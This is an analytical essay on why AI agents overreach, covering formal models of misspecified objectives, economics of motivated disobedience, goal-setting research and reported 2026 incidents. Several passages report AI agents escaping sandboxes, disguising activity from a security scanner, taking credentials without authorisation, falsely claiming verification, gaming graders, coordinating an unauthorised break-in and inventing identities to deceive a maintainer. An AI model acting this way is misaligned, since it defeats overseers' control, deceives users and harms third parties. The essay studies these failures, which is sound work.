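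One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value an outcome at the sum of its four amounts, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Having 5 of each gives a value of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a value of about 14.

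This loss is limited, as it was in the attention example. It would be unlimited if the value of the 10 units were log t₁ + log t₂, where t₁ goes to the rewarded task and t₂ to the other. An even split is then worth 3.22. With 9.9 units on the rewarded task and 0.1 on the other, the value is just below zero, and with 9.999 and 0.001 it is about −4.6. Moving the last tenth of a unit to the rewarded task raises the proxy, log t₁, by only 0.01, while the value falls without limit. Some real goods are like this. For example, no amount of free disk space makes up for losing the only copy of the passwords to a live system.

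Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. The main condition is that, for any standard one sets, a world changed far enough in any direction is either impossible or falls below that standard. (Formally, for every level of value, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set.) The robot will then end up below any given level of value if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. The typical reason is diminishing returns. The more the robot has raised a rewarded feature, the less each further unit of resources achieves there, while taking that unit from a depleted feature does as much harm as before or more.

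The proof starts with a level of value that counts as acceptable. Among the feasible states that reach this level, one has the highest proxy score. If we take a little away from an omitted feature in that state and spend the freed resources on a rewarded one, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score. It can't be acceptable, because the old state had the highest score of all the acceptable ones. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore leave the acceptable states. The argument works for any level of value and any method of optimisation.

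Two remedies provably work, but under conditions that are hard to meet. One is to limit the robot's impact. If the robot keeps every omitted feature exactly as it was, any gain in a suitably designed proxy is a gain in true value. But the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down, which is close to the original problem.

The other remedy is to update the objective during the run. A person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, since the robot could destroy a great deal between checks for a tiny gain in score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. The person should then reward the J features that currently yield the most value per unit of resources. In the attention example, if the agent is at 8 and 2, the person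 should reward the second task, where another unit is worth about twice as much, until the split is even. True value rises as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly the person reacts. Combining frequent updates with impact limits leads to the best possible state. The person must still know what matters most at each moment, and the robot must not obstruct the updates.

### Can a designer cover enough?

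A designer might instead try to write a more detailed objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how detailed it would need to be if it is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes. The designer needs to list many safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to reach any given one. If a capable agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach any particular outcome, the list needs about a million entries. Marklund and colleagues prove that the information required grows at least in proportion to the length of this list, and conclude that a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information.

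In their model, random behaviour is safe and competence causes catastrophes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. They also prove that a suitable proxy with little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only moderately.

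The basic bound assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is clearly false of human wishes. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend it to groups of similar outcomes. The weakest step in their argument that the requirement stays large is the assumption that all outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. An agent can surely achieve "the backups survive" in more circumstances than it can achieve any one exact future of the server.

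A March 2026 extension of the multitask model treats reward hacking as an equilibrium in which agents predictably respond to limited checking by under-investing in whatever their evaluation does not cover. The model assumes that quality has many dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that training effectively optimises what evaluation rewards, that resources are finite, and that the agent's tools interact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also counts neglect of what evaluation leaves out as a form of reward hacking.

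Let wᵢ be how much the principal cares about dimension i, and rᵢ how strongly evaluation rewards it. Let λ be the share of the agent's motivation that comes from evaluation. The rest comes from preferences the agent has adopted from the principal. The agent gives an evaluated dimension the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)wᵢ. It therefore neglects unevaluated dimensions whenever λ is above zero.

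The value an agent delivers depends heavily on λ. In the attention example, with both w's and the reward set to 1, an agent with λ = 1 puts all its attention on the rewarded task and delivers a value of 3.16. With λ = 0.8, the value is 3.72. With λ = 0.5, the agent shares half of the principal's concerns, splits its attention 8 to 2, and delivers 4.24, only 5% below the best possible value.

The model's other proved result is that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as agents gain tools. Five tools form 10 pairs that might interact badly, while fifty form 1,225. If developers can afford two interaction checks per tool, they can check every pair among five tools but only 8% of the pairs among fifty. Coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

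This proves less about harm than it seems to, because it counts all pairs of tools equally. A command line and a password store need to be tested together, but a calendar and a calculator probably don't. If most of the new pairs are harmless, gaming won't necessarily become more serious as agents get more tools. The uncovered share also can't exceed 100%, so it doesn't by itself show that gaming grows without limit. Researchers could test the prediction by giving the same AI model more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation ignores. *SpecBench* provides the closest existing evidence. It found that agents' hidden failures in combining features grew with the size of the software project, but it varied the amount of code rather than the number of tools.

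The model also rules out judging a whole run with one overall score, on the grounds that a single number covers only one dimension. This seems wrong, since √t₁ + √t₂ is a single number and an agent rewarded for it would split its attention evenly. The score has to respond to everything the principal cares about, which is hard to arrange.

Two further claims are conjectures: that above some level of capability, agents start working to make their output harder to evaluate, and that around this threshold, a more capable agent may leave its principal worse off. Both assume that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and the argument for the threshold is still incomplete. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can target the evaluation itself, but it doesn't show that a threshold exists.

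### What carries the result

All of these models combine scarcity, an objective that omits something valuable, and an agent that pursues the objective hard. Weakening any of these conditions reduces the damage. If work on the rewarded features also improves the unrewarded ones, the conflict disappears. If the agent stops early, it may stop near the point where overall value peaks. If somebody adds the omitted feature to the objective in time, the agent will work on that feature too.

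The models give different limits on the loss, mainly because they make different assumptions about value when something runs out. The loss was 29% when value was modelled with square roots, and it had no limit with logarithms. Neither theorem shows which assumption is closer to a given job. The square root is probably about right for an agent tidying temporary files, but it is wrong for an agent with access to the only backup.

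### Agents that know what people want

These models may not apply to language models, because they describe agents that know only what somebody has written down, while language models have learned a great deal about human wishes. The LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether GPT-4's success at following directions and respecting moral constraints means that alignment is easier than some researchers expected. If an agent understands the unstated wishes, perhaps a designer can cover all L features with one short instruction to do what the user would want.

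Human contracts work a little like this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that breaking it would be wrong, and also expects to suffer for it through a pay deduction, a lost job or a bad conscience. Understanding gives an agent only the knowledge, so in the equilibrium model an agent can know every wᵢ exactly and still have a λ close to 1.

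*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program and planned instead to copy the answer that the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that its exploits were what the user wanted, so misunderstanding explains part of the behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules of a game before breaking them.

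Understanding may even be necessary for this kind of cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures both how well models understand the gap between a proxy and the real goal and how often they exploit it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 for understanding and cheated 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion scored 0.60 to 0.65 and cheated 45 to 50% of the time. But an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest score, 0.82, and cheated 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models, so something other than understanding limited its cheating.

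Training appears to explain much of the difference in how often models cheat. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks whose scoring has exploitable weaknesses. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited them in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The two presumably understand users about equally well, so the gap suggests an effect of training, although it comes from a single pair of models. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models had an exploit rate of 0% on the same benchmark, which is good evidence that a capable model need not cheat, at least in the situations tested. METR warns that training against detectable cheating can also teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

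So the reply is right only about agents that have adopted people's wishes as their own, not about those that merely understand them. Even a well-meaning agent can lack information. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy projection of what the user has in mind that omits unstated assumptions and options the user rejected without mentioning. The administrator knew that the simulations needed 500 gigabytes a night but didn't say so. An agent that cared only about the administrator's wishes would still have to find that figure in the logs or ask for it.

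## Why a more motivated agent may obey less

In the models discussed so far, agents overreach because their objective contains errors or leaves something out. An agent whose objective is correct and complete can also overreach if it disagrees with its principal about how to achieve that objective.

The economics paper *Too Motivated?* (Van den Steen, 2005, revised 2007) analyses a case in which a principal gives an order, but the agent thinks another course of action would work better and must decide whether to obey. Both want the project to succeed, but they have different *priors* (the beliefs people bring to a question before they see the evidence) and disagree openly. Similarly, two doctors can read the same scan, hear each other out and still recommend different treatments.

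This agent already wants what the principal wants, so the usual reason for stronger incentives, to prevent shirking, does not apply. A bonus gives the agent more reason to avoid failure, and the agent believes that following the order makes failure more likely. Pay for performance can therefore create a conflict between the agent and the principal.

### A simplified case

A much simpler case than Van den Steen's model shows how this works. Suppose the agent thinks its own plan will succeed with probability 0.8 and the ordered plan with probability 0.6. Success is worth v to the agent, and disobeying costs it 10, perhaps through a reprimand or a bad conscience. Obeying is then worth 0.6v and disobeying 0.8v − 10, so the agent disobeys when

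0.2v > 10, or v > 50.

Two agents have the same beliefs and expect the same penalty of 10 for disobeying. The one with v = 40 expects to gain 8 by disobeying, so it obeys. The one with v = 60 expects to gain 12, so it disobeys.

In general, an agent disobeys when v × g > c, where v is the value it places on achieving its goal, g is how much it thinks following its own plan would raise the probability of success, and c is the penalty for disobeying. If c is 10 and g is 0.4, an agent with v = 30 disobeys. If g is only 0.05, v has to exceed 200. The penalty needed to keep an agent obedient grows in proportion to v. At v = 500 and g = 0.2, it is 100.

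Suppose the principal gives the ordered plan a 0.7 chance of success and the agent's plan only 0.5. Raising v from 40 to 60 then lowers the principal's estimate of success from 0.7 to 0.5, because the agent switches to its own plan. Even if the extra motivation makes the agent work harder and adds 0.05 to either plan's chance, the estimate is still only 0.55. A principal who can choose v should therefore keep it just below 50. Van den Steen also concludes that agents who are subject to authority will have weak incentives.

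The argument is about what a principal has reason to offer given its beliefs, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the agent's estimates are the accurate ones, disobedience raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended weak incentives, but their reason was that some of the work can't be measured. Van den Steen's reason applies even when everyone can measure the outcome perfectly. He finds that even then, it may be best to base pay on a subjective judgement of performance. A manager judging performance can presumably give credit for following the agreed plan, which a bonus for the outcome can't do.

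The value v can come from caring about the project as well as from pay. Van den Steen concludes that employees who care more are more likely to disobey. Firms that employ them have to coordinate work by means other than orders, and some firms may do better to look for people who care less. More intrinsic motivation can even leave everyone worse off, including the agent. In the simplified case, this could happen if the principal foresees the disobedience. Suppose success is worth 100 to the principal and the project costs 60 to run. The principal expects a return of 70 with an obedient agent and goes ahead, but expects only 50 with a disobedient one and cancels the project. The agent then loses something it cared about a great deal.

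The administrator of the research group's server might tell the agent to compress old logs rather than delete them. The agent might expect compression to free too little space before the night's simulations start. The more the agent cares about the simulations, the more likely it is to delete the logs anyway.

However, many disagreements between users and AI agents are easier to resolve than those in Van den Steen's model. The administrator may know that someone needs the logs tomorrow, and telling the agent would shrink g, perhaps to zero. An agent that can ask also has an option besides obeying or disobeying. The inequality matters for any disagreement that remains, and for agents that don't ask. It may also matter when the instruction is explicit, since telling OpenAI's o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one of METR's tasks.

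### Why legislatures put up with zealots

Governments often choose motivated agents, even though such agents may obey less. People who work at an environmental agency, for example, tend to care about the environment more than the average citizen does, and their views often differ from those of the politicians they serve. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) offers an explanation in which the legislature can't tell zealots, who care about policy, from slackers, who care only about material rewards.

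In their model, an official chooses a policy x, and the outcome is

y = x + ω,

where ω stands for everything that the official doesn't control. The legislature wants y to be 0. It sets the official's discretion, D, which means that x must lie between −D and D. A zealot wants y to equal some other number, the zealot's ideal. An official can also pay a cost to become an expert, which means learning ω before choosing x and so being able to offset it.

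Much of this expertise, such as knowing an agency's records system, is worth little outside government. Gailmard and Patty also assume that experienced officials could earn more elsewhere. Slackers therefore never become experts, and they leave. Zealots may become experts and stay if they get enough discretion to use what they know. In the paper's words, "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots." Job security strengthens the effect because it gives officials longer to benefit from what they have learned. Having many zealots weakens it because each can leave the hard work to a successor.

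The drawback is that policy moves towards what the zealots want. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ω is equally likely to be 3 or −3, the official is already an expert, and the legislature's loss is the distance between the outcome and 0.

| Zealot's ideal | Average loss, no discretion | Average loss, D = 3 | Average loss, unlimited discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
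| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Without discretion, nobody offsets the shock and the loss is always 3. With unlimited discretion, the zealot always produces their own ideal. A limit of 3 lets the official cancel a bad shock but not go much further. This limited discretion removes most of the loss when the ideal is 1, but no amount of discretion helps the legislature when the ideal is 6.

The legislature in this model can have "politicized competence" or no competence at all. A neutral expert would serve the legislature better, but nobody has a reason to become one. This result depends on the assumptions that the legislature can't pay for expertise directly or punish officials for bad outcomes, and that the zealots disagree with it at least a little. If the zealots agreed with it completely, it could have experts without drift.

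Van den Steen's agent shares the principal's aim but disagrees about the means, whereas the zealot in the other paper wants a different outcome. An AI agent that pursues its task too far is usually closer to Van den Steen's agent. But it can resemble a zealot if it cares about the disk while its principal cares about the whole research group.

Gailmard and Patty's reason for tolerating zealots looks weaker for AI, because developers give a model expertise by training it and don't have to offer it influence over policy in return. Neutral competence should therefore be possible in principle. In practice, training for skill may also produce some zeal, because rewarding a model for finished tasks rewards both knowing what to do and refusing to give up. The case for limited discretion carries over more easily. An agent that may delete anything within the temporary folders can use most of its knowledge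 of the disk without putting anybody's results at risk.

### What goals do to people

Both economic models assume that agents weigh costs and benefits consistently. Psychologists have studied how people actually behave when given a demanding goal. In 1990, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting. Most focused on the benefits of specific, challenging goals, which generally led to better performance than vague ones such as "do your best."

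Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether such goals also make people lie about their results. In each of seven rounds, they gave 154 students seven letters and one minute to make as many words as possible. They told one group only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

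The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, for each round, whether they had made at least nine valid words. The researchers left the room. Students in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of fourteen dollar bills and returned the rest. Everyone put their word lists and reports in separate sealed boxes, so it seemed that nobody could compare them. But each student had received different letters in a final round, so the researchers could match the lists to the reports without learning anyone's name.

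On average, students with a goal falsely claimed success in 11% of the rounds they had missed, compared with 3% for students told to do their best. Among students with a goal, the figure was 13% with the payment and 8% without it. A goal therefore increased lying even when students had no money to gain, and the effect was strongest when they had only just missed the target. The goals had less effect on performance. Students averaged 6.17 valid words with a paid goal, 5.83 with an unpaid one and 5.46 without a goal, and these differences could be due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that features of the task, such as the time pressure, hid some of the usual benefit of goals.

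*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) makes a broader case against goals, comparing them to a prescription drug with serious side effects. It distinguishes lying about whether one met a goal, as the students did, from using unethical methods to meet it, which is closer to overreach. In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears set its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. They made real sales by unethical means, much as an agent that uses a borrowed password to free disk space does free the space.

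Goals can also narrow people's attention. In one experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues describe, students proofread a paragraph with both grammar and content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told specifically to correct one. Other research found that people with specific, challenging goals choose riskier gambles. A stronger objective likewise means riskier choices in an AI agent. Some goals instead make people stop too soon. New York taxi drivers who aimed for a fixed daily income went home early on rainy days, when they could have earned the most.

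Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused their critics of relying too much on anecdotes and of poor scholarship in general, CBS News reported. They accepted the result of the word experiment but asked whether it was typical. They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

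Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, agreed that the finding wasn't typical and explained that studies of goal setting rarely give people a chance to cheat. They conceded that anecdotes don't prove causes, but argued that they can show where to look. Latham and Locke (2009), in *Science and Ethics*, then discussed what should count as evidence against goal setting.

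The critics are right that we can't learn how often goals lead to cheating from hundreds of studies in which nobody could cheat. (Similarly, we can't learn how often AI agents cheat from a benchmark that records only whether they finished the task.) But the critics' stories about companies don't settle the question either, because they chose companies where something had gone wrong, and we don't know how many others set similar goals without trouble. The word experiment is the best evidence in the dispute, and it shows a modest effect on small lies among students.

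The word experiment also doesn't show how much supervision would help. All the students believed that nobody could check on them, so it shows only that goals increase lying without supervision. Ordóñez and colleagues do recommend supervision, and they name lax oversight as one of the things that lead people with goals to cheat. This fits the economists' rule that strong incentives call for close monitoring.

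Some of the suggested causes are hard to apply to AI. Schweitzer and colleagues think that people enjoy claiming to have reached a goal and find it painful to admit that they narrowly missed. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes a 2014 experiment by David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez that linked a series of difficult goals to exhaustion, and exhaustion to unethical behaviour. A language model doesn't get tired in this sense, however long it works. If AI agents behave like the students, it is probably for other reasons, such as training that rewards passing a test but not narrowly failing it.

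### What motivation can mean for a language model

A language model may not have any motivation that could be too strong. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI agents often lack competence rather than motivation, and contrasts them with a chief executive who disloyally makes decisions for personal gain at the shareholders' expense. If an AI customer-service agent gives wrong information about a company's policies because the situation is unfamiliar, it lacks competence, and paying it more for correct answers wouldn't help.

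Kolt's own article describes a competent AI agent that runs an online business and makes a profit through ethically dubious practices, because profit is easier to measure than good conduct. Kolt also quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." Maximizing in this sense is a kind of motivation, although it has nothing to do with money.

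His doubts about the usual ways of controlling agents don't depend on the competence argument. Even human agents are hard to monitor, since principals often hire them because they lack the agents' expertise. AI agents may also work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, take actions that nobody would have predicted, or make business decisions that are hard to judge even afterwards. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and using them might make people trust the agents more. Monitoring also only identifies a problem, which somebody still has to act on.

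Enforcement is harder still. A principal can dismiss a human agent, seek legal penalties or damage the agent's reputation. Switching off an AI agent may be disruptive if important work depends on it, and fines, prison and public criticism won't deter an agent that doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation. Developers could try to build agents that do value these things, but Kolt warns that an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off.

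In the simplified case, these penalties are part of c, the cost of disobeying. If the penalties have no effect on an AI agent, c consists only of whatever reluctance to disobey it learned in training. An agent with no such reluctance would disobey over the slightest disagreement, however weak its motivation.

Kolt's case is weaker in some respects than it first appears. As he notes, AI agents can keep detailed records of everything they do, developers can read their intermediate reasoning, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. Developers can also retrain a misbehaving model, which changes the agent itself rather than threatening it with a penalty. His proposals include making AI agents more visible to their overseers and holding the people and companies behind them liable for harm.

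Objective strength is about trade-offs, which we can look for in an agent's choices without deciding whether it wants anything in the way that people do. Researchers could turn the earlier example of the old folder into a test by keeping the chance that someone still needs it at 0.01 and varying how much space deleting it would free. If an agent starts to delete at 1 gigabyte, it is acting as though losing a needed folder were as bad as losing 100 gigabytes of free space. If another agent waits until 60 gigabytes, it is acting as though the loss were as bad as losing 6,000 gigabytes, so its objective of freeing space is weaker.

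Incompetence can look like a strong objective in such a test. An agent that values a needed folder as much as 10,000 gigabytes of free space will still delete it to free just over 1 gigabyte if it wrongly believes there is only a one in ten thousand chance that the folder is needed. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving the agent the correct probability and checking that it has understood. If it then leaves the folder alone, the problem was incompetence, but if it still deletes the folder, better information won't help.

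The test also measures only the ratio of drive to restraint. Doubling both v and c in the simplified case leaves every choice the same, so an agent with a strong drive and strong restraint can behave exactly like one with little of either. If an agent disobeys more often after further training, we can't tell from its behaviour in such a test whether the training strengthened the drive or weakened the restraint.

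The ratio may not be a fixed property of the model either. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more under standing instructions to persist. Those instructions presumably didn't make it less skilled, which is evidence that a lack of skill alone doesn't explain its failures. They may have strengthened its drive to finish the task. But a model told to keep going until the work is done could also take that as permission for steps it would otherwise have asked about, in which case it has misjudged what it is allowed to do.

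## How AI agents push past obstacles

An agent has little reason to overreach until something gets in the way of its approved approach, such as a failed login, a blocked download or a task with no solution. It can then stop and tell the user, try another permitted approach, or bypass the obstacle.

An obstacle can lead an agent to break the rules even if its drive and restraint stay the same. In the simplified case of the disobedient agent, the agent breaks the rules when v × g > c, where v is how much it values its goal, g is how much breaking the rules raises its chance of success, and c is how averse it is to disobeying, on the same scale as v. Suppose v is 40 and c is 10. If the approved route has a 0.6 chance of success and an unauthorised one has 0.8, then g is 0.2 and v × g is 8, so the agent obeys. If an error then cuts the approved route's chance to zero, g rises to 0.8 and v × g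 to 32, so the agent breaks the rules.

### What training can teach about dead ends

When developers reward a long run only if its final result passes a check, training makes the steps of successful runs more likely, whatever those steps were.

Suppose an agent in training often meets a refusal, such as a "permission denied" message. In half of these runs, it stops and reports the problem, which scores 0. In the other half, it looks for a way around the refusal, which succeeds one time in five and scores 1 point when it does. The average reward across all these runs is then 0.1. Many training methods compare each run with the average, and here stopping scores 0.1 below it, while looking for a way around scores 0.1 above it on average. The agent therefore learns to keep looking, even though most attempts fail.

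Many workarounds are harmless. If a website is down, any user would want the agent to download the file from another one. Borrowing a colleague's password is different, but a reward that depends only on the result is the same in both cases. Giving the agent a flat 0.3 points for stopping would train it to stop rather than persist, since persisting scores only 0.2 on average. But it would also train the agent to give up on faults it could have fixed properly, so the grader has to judge whether stopping was right.

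OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains the most direct evidence that training can work this way. The evidence comes from the training of an internal research model that later led the break-in at Hugging Face. During its investigation, the company found that an agent asked to recreate a software package had obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. The agent had briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

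OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and measured how often agents searched for hidden files, inspected system settings or probed the limits of their tools. The rate rose as training went on, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the break-in. The company's technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, also describes the model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work."

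Anthropic searched its own training for the source of a related problem, in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while reasoning, against the evidence, that they were simulated. It found similar reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate didn't increase over the course of training, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. This result is compatible with the earlier finding because biased reasoning isn't the same as persistence, but it is a reason not to blame every such incident on rewards for finishing tasks.

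OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that also assess how an agent completed its task. These graders reward a model for correctly recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Persistence in everyday work

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was also trying it out within the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

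One test was based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The AI agent being tested found a real improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit results to a public repository on GitHub. The agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI had set up to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up at this point.

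OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. One of these came from another company's AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the method.

The two sets of instructions did conflict, so the model may have misjudged which one applied, but that doesn't explain the hour it spent on the sandbox. A second case is harder to explain as confusion. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

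OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem. Forgetting can't be the only cause, because a model that states it is circumventing a scanner hasn't forgotten the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, retrained it and restored limited access with closer monitoring. By 20 July, several weeks later, the company had seen no further serious circumvention. When it replayed the earlier situations, the safeguards still missed some minor incidents. In one, the model explored its user's machines and tried to enter those of other employees, without a good reason.

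OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, was more prone to unwanted actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Such actions remain rare. A newer model might take more of them only because people give it harder work, which brings more obstacles. To rule this out, OpenAI had both models continue real coding sessions from inside the company, starting from the same points, while another AI model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then graded their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took more of the seriously unwanted actions, so the difference lies at least partly in the model.

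The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked an AI judge to pick the real session from a pair, the judge chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Monitoring of the model's actual use inside the company showed an increase of similar size.

In most of the system card's examples, the agent lacked something it needed for its task. One agent could not find the three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it chose three others. In another case, a user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running on a remote machine, but the job could no longer read its files. Without the user's authorisation, the agent searched hidden folders for login credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. A third agent updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. This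 is misreporting rather than overreach, but it also gets the agent past a step it had not completed.

Persistence may be part of the cause at the highest reasoning settings, where a model thinks longest before acting. OpenAI has not confirmed this, because the comparison shows that the two models differ but not which change caused the difference.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret text called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer.

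OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and then a way to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

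Impossible tasks contributed heavily to this behavior. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they searched Hugging Face's servers for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

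METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and classified the reasons for joining that appeared in their reasoning. Most agents had several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider access or login credentials | 66 |
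| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough. METR's three investigators had six days to cover over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the reading and did not check the classifications in detail. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents' account was too charitable.

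METR found that the task instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness, and that agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. It found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early reports had suggested that the agents did not understand what they were doing, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they might not even have considered it cheating.

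Some agents refused. One looked at what others were doing on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Others vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because they thought it would manipulate a real person. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

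Commitment to the assigned task explains much of this, but some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help other agents. One agent, which still had a very large budget, worried that it would forfeit its chance, then decided, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score could have left such risks to others, but METR saw little sign of agents doing so.

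OpenAI believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents are meant to work as a team. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The break-in therefore began with the pursuit of a test result taken too far, and a group of agents turned it into something larger that no single agent's objective fully explains.

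### Fake identities in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

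In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute found no resulting harm.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to solve the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models trained to behave well would need such instructions.

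In October, AISI published a follow-up study on why Mythos 5 had carried on with the attack. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Editing the summary in some versions to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked directly, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, but it still went ahead in other replays.

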